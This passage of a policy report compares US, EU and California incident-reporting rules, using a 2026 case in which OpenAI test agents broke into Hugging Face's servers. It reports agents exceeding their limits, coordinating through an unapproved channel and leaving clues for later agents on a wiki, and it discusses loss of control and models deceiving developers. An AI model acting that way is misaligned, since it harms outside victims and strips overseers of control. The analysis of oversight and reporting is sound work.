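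OpenAI's statement on day 9 gave reasons both to lower the grade and to raise it. The stolen data became less worrying, because the company responsible was cooperating and had no plan to sell or exploit it. But the statement also showed that models under test could break into a well-run company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI released one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public that month, though it had reduced the model's safeguards for the tests.

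CISA's scoring method accounts for the first of these facts but barely for the second. One of its eight factors is the attacker's apparent identity, and an analyst would presumably score a cooperative American company lower than an unknown intruder. The score might therefore have fallen on the day the incident became more alarming as evidence about AI. The factor for potential impact doesn't correct this, since it measures what would happen if the victim's services stopped and leaves out what the same models might later do to a different victim.

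By day 45, much more was known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The direct damage still looks modest on a national scale. Orange fits better mainly because of the effect on public confidence. OpenAI itself was calling the incident a "warning shot" for the world, and 15 state attorneys general had demanded more information. An analyst who wanted proof of lost confidence, such as customers leaving, could have kept the rating at yellow.

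The incident therefore reaches the threshold for a significant cyber incident one to six weeks late. If the facts in the August reports had all been available on 13 July, an orange rating would have been easy to justify while the agents were still running. An incident whose cause was unknown would have rated low on almost any scale, so the levels themselves are not the main obstacle in this case.

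### What the US government said and did

On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, but did not say when the briefing took place (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes the federal timeline as unclear and reports that the FBI declined to comment. No public record found so far shows that the incident was assigned a severity level or that a Cyber Unified Coordination Group was formed to handle it.

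Legislators acted more visibly. Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would let federal officials order companies to disable dangerous models. A coordination group under PPD-41 has no such power. In a 31 July letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing and expressed concern that it had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in late August.

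On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face's announcement, the White House launched an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run jointly. It helps companies and agencies check, rank and fix software flaws, which AI models now find in very large numbers (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The clearinghouse could help close the flaws that agents exploit, but it is not meant to stop the agents themselves. Gold also reports that the White House had already restricted new models in other ways, such as an export-control ban on an Anthropic model, which it later lifted, and a request that OpenAI limit a release. Officials can therefore put pressure on an AI developer without using the cyber procedures, but outsiders can't tell in advance what would prompt them to do so.

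### When the AI system is the source

American cyber law centers on a victim and the secrecy, accuracy or availability of its systems and data. Hugging Face easily qualifies as a victim, but what happened in OpenAI's test environment is harder to classify, because the most important event there was that the company's own software exceeded its limits.

CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named that kind of event an "SI control incident" in a joint document of 16 October 2026. The document lists ten key practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. It defines an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep humans in charge. "SI" stands for "super intelligence",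 but the system need not be superhuman. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* explains that an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use the term in place of "AI" while keeping the existing legal definition of AI.

According to National Law Review's detailed account of the document, a cybersecurity incident has a system as its target, while an SI control incident has an AI system as its source. One event can be both. The document's examples also go beyond hacking to include agents that operate physical equipment in unauthorised ways, or that contact outsiders or make payments without permission.

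An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, or by a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the model. The agencies treat both as instructed because a person caused the behaviour.

| Event | Cyber incident? | SI control incident? |
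|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Yes | No |
| Agents under test break into another company | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak private files | Yes | No, because an adversary gave the instruction |
| An agent makes an unauthorised payment from an account it has permission to use | Probably not | Yes, if the payment is significant |
| A faulty update makes a hospital's model rank sick patients too low | Probably not | No, because the model is still doing its assigned task |

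The last three rows apply the definitions to invented cases, and a lawyer could dispute some of the answers. The real case is also unclear, because OpenAI had asked its models to attempt advanced hacking. Only the target and methods of the attack on Hugging Face were uninstructed. Some agents also acted on messages from other agents. The definition seems to cover this, because it includes "one or more" agents, so an investigator can treat the whole group as the source.

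The definition does not require anyone to have been harmed. As worded, it would probably have counted the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May as an SI control incident, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The document also covers an "SI control near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident although the risk of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. This kind of near miss can occur earlier in the chain of events than the OECD's, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An agent's failed attempt to get past a control may count even though no one is close to being hurt.

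A definition that applies this early could give a government the warning that the cyber levels did not give in July. It would also produce many more reports, and a company could still decide that a strange episode during testing was not "significant" enough to report. OpenAI's team saw the behaviour in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it, so a better definition would have helped only if someone had applied it.

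### What the key practices ask companies to do

The document lists severity scoring among the preparations a company should make, along with drills, channels for receiving reports and independent auditors. National Law Review describes no common scale and no score at which a government agency would step in. Two companies could therefore score the same escape differently. Federal agencies can also score the same outage differently, but CISA at least adds its own rating to theirs.

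The practices are much firmer on shutdown. The agencies in effect recommend an automatic trigger inside the company that stops affected agents. They also call for the company to pause similar agents and check that its controls work before restarting anything.

Under the practices, a company should first meet any legal duty to report to the government, including to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily send details of AI control incidents and near misses to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These reports should concentrate on what the agents did without permission and why, which a list of compromised machines would not show. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The accounts of the practices mention no duty on either centre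 to grade a report, pass it to the White House or ask for a coordination group.

The whole document is voluntary, but National Law Review expects courts, insurers and customers to use it as a benchmark for what a careful developer does. That is plausible, though such a benchmark matters mostly after an incident, when people argue about blame.

The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, makes a sharper complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He argues that NIST's document mainly addresses developers, so it offers little to an organisation in Hugging Face's position. He counts roughly 30 episodes of unauthorised behaviour during training or testing that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half reached an outside party. His company sells help to potential victims, so he has a reason to stress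 the gap, but Hugging Face did have to work out for itself what had attacked it.

### NIST's plan for its incident-response guide

Many American organisations base their handling of cyber incidents on NIST's guide SP 800-61, last revised in April 2025. In May 2026, two months before the intrusion, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on what to change for AI. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), distinguished two kinds of incident. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone attacks an AI system. In an "AI-induced incident", the use or failure of an AI system causes harm, and the examples include help with a bioweapon, encouragement of a user's delusions and failures in critical infrastructure.

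NIST published its findings and a road map without deadlines in November. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its guide, SP 800-61, for cyber incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The hospital's faulty update would fall under Part B, the less certain of the two. SP 800-61 tells organisations how to handle incidents, so a revision could improve the reports that reach the government without settling when the government should act on them.

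At the same workshop, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warned against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. The forum represents large AI developers, which have an interest in fewer and slower reporting duties, and it also argued against short deadlines in its slides. The warning is still sound, because Hugging Face told law enforcement within days and that report did nothing to stop the agents at OpenAI.

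### Should the cyber template be extended to AI?

The main advantage of the US cyber template is that it already exists. The FBI and CISA have the staff, have worked together in coordination groups, and can request another group without a new law. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises on AI security incidents that the agency ran with companies and infrastructure operators and used to write a playbook. A new AI emergency body would need years to build the same contacts.

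Much of the work after the Hugging Face intrusion was ordinary cyber work, such as tracing stolen credentials, finding the other accounts the agents had used and warning their owners. A coordination group could also have asked every large AI developer to compare its logs with Hugging Face's. The group might not have saved much time, though. The SolarWinds group formed three days after the public disclosure, and at that pace a group would have formed here on 19 July, the day OpenAI's own alert went off. A group would help more if the developer never noticed the intrusion itself.

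The template would work best if the victim were a federal agency, because agencies must notify CISA within an hour of identifying a compromise. An AI incident at an agency is a realistic prospect. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports former CISA chief information officer Bob Costello as saying that an incident like the Hugging Face one could begin in government with authorised security testing.

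The first difficulty is that some harm doesn't come from a hack. The Mitiga co-founder mentions a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. No one had broken into a police computer, so a cyber analyst would have had nothing to grade, yet officers might have acted on the tip. Officials could stretch a system's "accuracy" to cover false messages and bad medical rankings. But cyber specialists would then have to judge policing and medicine, and the eight scoring factors, which include how far an intruder has got into a network, would be little help.

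The second is that there may be no attacker to find. One of the three parts of the PPD-41 structure, the FBI's "threat response", exists to identify the people behind an attack and disrupt them. In the July case, OpenAI's announcement established who was responsible, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Only OpenAI could do the urgent jobs, which were to stop every related agent, preserve the records and find out whether other tests had the same fault. Under PPD-41, the government is supposed to stay out of a private victim's business decisions. That makes sense for a company someone has robbed, but less for one whose own software is doing the damage. In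 July, OpenAI was the source of the attack, the main witness and also one of the victims.

Speed is a problem for any procedure that requires people to meet. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than humans can respond, and most of the attack on Hugging Face took place over one weekend. Government can't solve this by grading incidents faster, which is a good reason to leave the first shutdown to automatic controls at the company, as the October practices do, and to use a coordination group for the slower work of finding victims and deciding when testing may resume.

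The cyber template could therefore be extended to cases like this one with fairly small changes. Developers would have to report a loss of control before an outsider is hurt, and an agency would need responsibility for grading those reports by what the system might do next. Non-cyber harms need a separate route, led by health or financial regulators. CISA helped write the October practices, but Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it had no visible part in the AI task force the White House was promoting at the time. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. It would also lack the people who know how to grade an incident.

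## What counts as a serious incident in EU law, and how fast must it be reported?

The American practices for AI control incidents are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes reporting a legal duty with deadlines. The Act has two reporting routes. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of products such as lifts, and software for sensitive work such as hiring, lending or running a power grid. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

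Article 73 requires a public authority to respond to a report within a week, but the article will probably apply to almost nothing before December 2027. Article 55 already applies but sets no deadline for the authority that receives the report.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on reporting under Article 73. It missed that date and published a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), but none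 appears to have been published. Companies can use the draft to predict how the Commission reads the law, but it is not binding, and parts of it are still unfinished notes.

The Act doesn't define "incident". According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system malfunctions when it doesn't work as intended or falls short of the performance its provider has promised in the technical documentation. (The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.) A misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or a temporary outage counts as a malfunction. This part of the definition is easy to meet, so whether an event is reportable depends mostly on the harm.

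The events in the next table are invented, and the answers follow the Commission's draft.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health | A system ranks a patient too low, and the delay leads to an extra night in hospital | A nurse spots the wrong ranking, and a doctor sees the patient in time |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A control system destroys an electricity substation that will take years to replace | A control system blacks out a region for a day, and engineers restore the power without lasting damage |
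| (c) Infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | A hiring tool rejects applicants of one ethnic group across a large company | A hiring tool rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity, in an isolated error |
| (d) Serious harm to property | A lift's safety system fails and wrecks the lift | The same failure scratches the doors, and the lift keeps running |
| (d) Serious harm to the environment | A waterworks system releases chemicals that damage a wetland for years | A brief release disperses within hours and does no lasting damage |

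The threshold for harm to health is fairly low. The draft counts a hospital stay, a longer stay than planned, a temporary loss of a bodily function, and treatment to prevent such a loss. It also counts a psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day.

The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. The OECD's definition has the same test. A day-long blackout could easily threaten lives, which would make it serious, but it would not be irreversible. If someone who depends on a ventilator at home dies during the blackout, the event becomes reportable as a death. The draft's examples of irreversible damage include contaminated soil, a lost satellite, and patient or financial records that nobody can reconstruct. Under the draft, the provider should send an initial report if it doesn't yet know whether the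 damage is permanent.

The Act doesn't require infringements of fundamental rights to be serious, so read literally, it could make every unlawful rejection by a hiring tool a serious incident. To avoid too many such reports, the Commission's draft covers only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. The words "large scale" aren't in Article 3(49), and a court could reject the Commission's reading.

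Property damage counts as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The cost of the damage isn't decisive, but the draft says it should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

These harms must already have happened, a requirement that some designers of severity scales criticise. Stolen model weights would not qualify by themselves, nor would an agent's escape from a test environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) raised a different problem, that authorities will struggle to apply the threshold uniformly. Under Article 73, each national authority will receive its own reports, so authorities could easily interpret "serious" differently.

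### When the clock starts

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the text of the article as it stood in July 2026. A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where it happened. The basic rule has two parts. The provider has to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must in any case report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If *L* is the day on which it establishes the link or its likelihood, and *A* is the day on which it becomes aware, then:

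latest day for the report = the earlier of *L* and *A* + 15.

A provider therefore can't wait for certainty. Under the draft, a malfunction counts as the cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can be indirect. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, the misreading still counts as a cause of the harm. But the draft excludes harm that comes from users' unexpected mistakes.

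Two kinds of harm have shorter limits. If someone dies, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link to its AI system, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. For serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days.

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries. One version of the test requires the same operator to be causing the same kind of harm in at least three member states at once. This is the closest Article 73 comes to adding up related harms. But under the draft, the event must also be a serious incident in its own right, so a company couldn't reach the threshold by committing many trivial breaches.

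Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must also tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

Suppose that a hospital patient dies on 1 March after the model from the earlier example ranks her too low. On 3 March, the hospital tells the developer that it suspects the model. The developer now has grounds for suspicion and should report at once. The final deadline is less clear, because Article 73 refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" without saying when the deployer's knowledge applies. The ten days end on 13 March if they run from the developer's awareness, but on 11 March if they run from the hospital's. One could also argue that the hospital knew only of a death on 1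 March and became aware of a serious AI incident on 3 March. On that reading, a slow investigation could delay the start of the ten days.

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft gives software updates and overwritten logs as examples. The hospital model's developer would therefore have to tell the authorities before running tests that change the model, which seems a small delay if it preserves the evidence.

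### Exceptions for hospitals and power grids

The hospital's report might not go to an AI regulator. If a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires only reports about fundamental rights. Software that decides which patients a doctor sees first could well be a medical device, and the hospital would then report the death through the medical device system. Medical device authorities know more about patient safety, but they may be less likely to check whether the same model is failing in other kinds of product.

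Critical infrastructure has a similar exception. Many energy and water companies already report under NIS2, the EU's network security directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Article 73 limits reports under the AI Act to violations of fundamental rights when the *provider* is subject to equivalent reporting rules. In places, the draft guidance goes further and applies this limit to AI systems that manage infrastructure such as electricity or water. If the final guidance keeps that wording, the two-day limit for infrastructure failures will apply to very few of the systems most likely to cause them.

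But another passage says that an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The wording of Article 73 suggests a way to reconcile the two passages. A grid operator that builds its own AI system would report under NIS2, while an outside software company that isn't subject to NIS2 would report under the AI Act. The Commission has promised to explain how the reporting laws interact.

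### Did the 2026 Omnibus postpone Article 73?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

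The Omnibus does not explicitly postpone Article 73. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Omnibus leaves unchanged the dates it doesn't specifically address. In September, *Article 73* on the widely used reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave August 2026 as the start date.

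In practice, though, the reporting duty seems to have been postponed too. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until those rules apply, no system legally has that status, so a company probably can't owe a report about one.

The transitional rule in Article 111 supports the same conclusion. Under this rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III's start date only if those systems later undergo significant changes in design. Systems on sale today therefore appear to be exempt for now, and many could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

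The Omnibus moves machinery to separate legislation. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to that legislation that reflect the high-risk rules, including Article 73. The stated aim is to avoid a legal gap and to match the start of the relevant high-risk rules. This is a further sign that legislators did not think providers were already reporting serious incidents with high-risk machinery.

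Most likely, Article 73 is formally in force but has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. No published decision found so far confirms this. A cautious company might still report a death voluntarily, since reporting is a small burden and a court could interpret the law differently.

### The separate route for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change Article 55. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also describe possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, tell national authorities. The only time limit in the article is "without undue delay".

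The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI *systems*, while Article 55 is about *models*. A model is the trained component, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. The Commission's draft acknowledges the mismatch and refers companies to other documents, mainly the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the law. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter covers serious incidents. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets Article 55 in some other way.

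The table compares the code's time limits, as listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, with those of Article 73. Both sets run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, subject to the doubts about deployers described above.

| | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Usually a national authority | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
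| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | Not a listed harm | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
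| Final report | No separate deadline | Within 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The five-day category is the most important difference because a company that follows the code reports stolen model weights even if nobody has been harmed yet. The code therefore covers some hazards before any harm is confirmed, but only for signatories and only in cybersecurity.

The regular updates are also useful because facts about a fast-moving incident change, and a single report can leave officials with a false picture. According to act legal, one would expect the reporting template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Companies may group similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident.

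The Hugging Face intrusion shows how these limits might work. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July 2026 and said so publicly the next day. If it became aware on 20 July, an initial report under the five-day limit would have been due by 25 July. That deadline would have done little to speed up disclosure, because OpenAI had already made its agents' involvement public. Follow-up reports could have been more useful, since OpenAI disclosed further affected accounts on 28 July and published its technical report only in late August. The deadlines would not have helped with the warning signs in late May, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet know how important those signs were.

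### One incident reported and another not

In early September 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave clues for later agents between 11 May and 2 July. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

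The incident doesn't clearly fit any of the four harms in Article 3(49), since nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and the damage to the website looks minor. It fits the code's cybersecurity category better, though one could dispute whether the breach was serious. OpenAI may have reported it out of caution, or because the Commission was already asking questions. The Commission's spokesman declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it met any deadline.

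Later that month, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the lack of a report as a failure to meet the EU's rules, but acknowledged that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Without a published view from the Commission, OpenAI can argue that the incident fell below the threshold.

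*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act may not cover models that a developer uses only internally, since much of it is about products on the EU market. If an agent built on an unreleased model broke out of a test, the developer's lawyers could argue that no such product existed yet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. That suggests the Commission would resist the argument, but nobody has tested it in court.

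### What authorities may order after a report

National authorities and the Commission divide enforcement between them, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid arrangement in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. If a small German company builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, a German authority supervises the tool. If OpenAI builds the hiring tool itself, the Commission's AI Office supervises it and receives the incident reports. The European Commission's *Article 75* page sets out this division. According to the page, the AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, but national authorities still supervise systems that developers build on their own models for critical infrastructure or for products such as medical devices.

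Under Article 73, a market surveillance authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must take "appropriate measures" within seven days. These measures come from the EU's product safety rules, which allow an authority to ban, withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk if nothing milder will work. The AI Office has the same seven-day deadline when it is the supervisor.

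The seven-day duty ties a report to a response more firmly than anything in the American cyber procedures, but an authority may reasonably decide that the appropriate measure is to ask for more information. National authorities also have to tell the Commission about every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it", so the Act allows for cases where they do nothing. And if Article 73 has almost no systems to apply to before December 2027, the seven-day duty will rarely apply before then either.

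The AI Office has strong powers over the AI systems it supervises. It can do the following:

- order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works
- order a company to keep data and documents
- inspect offices, copy records and question staff
- order a company that breaks the rules to comply within a reasonable period
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it obeys certain orders
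- restrict a system or remove it from the market, after notifying the national authorities concerned.

It can inspect and demand information before opening a formal investigation. But before finding that a company has broken the rules, it must share its preliminary findings and respect the company's right to defend itself. These safeguards are appropriate for a fine but would be slow if officials needed to stop a dangerous system the same day. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

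The powers over general-purpose models come from other articles and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the rule that gives the Commission exclusive authority to enforce providers' obligations, though national bodies may ask it to act. The Commission can demand information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

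The Commission has begun by requesting information from companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests made on 29 August 2026. Some went to leading developers about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab 48 instead reports that the 30 or so companies were asked about safety measures, and that the Commission was still reviewing their answers in October. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

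Article 55 has no equivalent of the seven-day rule, so the AI Office has no fixed deadline for deciding how to act on a report, even though the models the article covers could cause the largest emergencies. When OpenAI's report arrived, the Commission said it was examining the report and was in close contact with the company. The article required nothing more of the Commission. The AI Office could have opened an evaluation of the model or taken no further action.

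### No route to a crisis response

Articles 55 and 73 set no severity level above "serious incident". They don't provide for reports to activate a crisis plan, however many there are, and they don't specify when the AI Office should alert ministers or the Commission's president. The EU has political crisis arrangements for other emergencies, but neither article links incident reports to them.

National authorities notify the Commission of serious incidents under the rules of the EU's rapid-alert system for dangerous products. That system could warn 27 countries about a faulty model much as it warns them about a faulty toy, and it could let the Commission notice when the same model is behind incidents in several countries. The European Commission's draft lists an early warning system among its aims, specifically to help market surveillance authorities spot harmful patterns. Its section on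 what the Commission itself should do is one line long: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

An AI incident that is also a large cyberattack could reach crisis arrangements through the EU's cybersecurity rules, which have a separate category for large-scale incidents. There is no such route for a hiring tool that discriminates in ten countries or a chatbot that harms thousands of users. In those cases, an official at the AI Office or in a national government would have to read the report, recognise how serious the incident was and decide to pass it on.

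## Which AI incidents must be reported under US state law, and does a report trigger a response?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to the state. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws define a reportable incident in almost the same way, and most of the definition covers events only after they have caused harm. State officials must review every report and include it in anonymous annual statistics, but the laws don't require them to do anything more in response.

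### What California counts as a critical safety incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must report four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Must harm have happened? | An example that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | Yes, to a person | Thieves copy the weights, and nobody is hurt |
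| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Yes, but damage to property can be enough | A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that could never have done more than $10 million of damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Yes, to a person | Agents escape a test and break into another company, with no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No | The model does this in a test designed to provoke it |

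For stolen weights and loss of control, the injury must be bodily but doesn't have to be serious, so one broken wrist would be enough. The bodily requirement probably excludes the psychological illnesses that count under the EU's draft guidance.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

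- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some disasters that kill many people. If a frontier model gave 60 emergency patients too low a priority and all of them died, the developer would probably not have to report the deaths to California, because the model would have been doing its assigned job badly. It is also unclear how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause before the developer has to report it. A developer could argue that the harm itself must exceed the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold, while the state's attorney general could reply that any harm counts once a risk of that size has begun to materialise.

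Deception is the only one of the four triggers that can apply before any harm occurs, and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how narrow it is. Nobody was physically injured, so OpenAI's loss of control alone wasn't reportable. The company would have had to report the incident only if its agents had deceived it, rather than just exceeded their limits, and if the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests might not have covered OpenAI, because it had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

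Summaries of the state laws often leave out the injury condition. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to model weights as reportable in Illinois, although the state's law has the same condition as California's. Capitol News Illinois (2026) described the Illinois duty as covering any incident that could cause harm, and gave the property threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion. SB 53 adds to the confusion because its whistleblower section contains a second definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what a developer must report.

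### California's deadlines

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency.

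The statute doesn't name a recipient for the urgent report, though Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reads as though both reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer could therefore call the FBI on the first day and not tell the Office until the fifteenth. That may be fine if the FBI can deal with the danger alone, but if people have to evacuate or hospitals have to prepare, the office that would organise this may learn of the danger late.

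The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require an estimate of severity or of how many people are still at risk. A developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report the same incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

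### New York's and Illinois' faster deadlines

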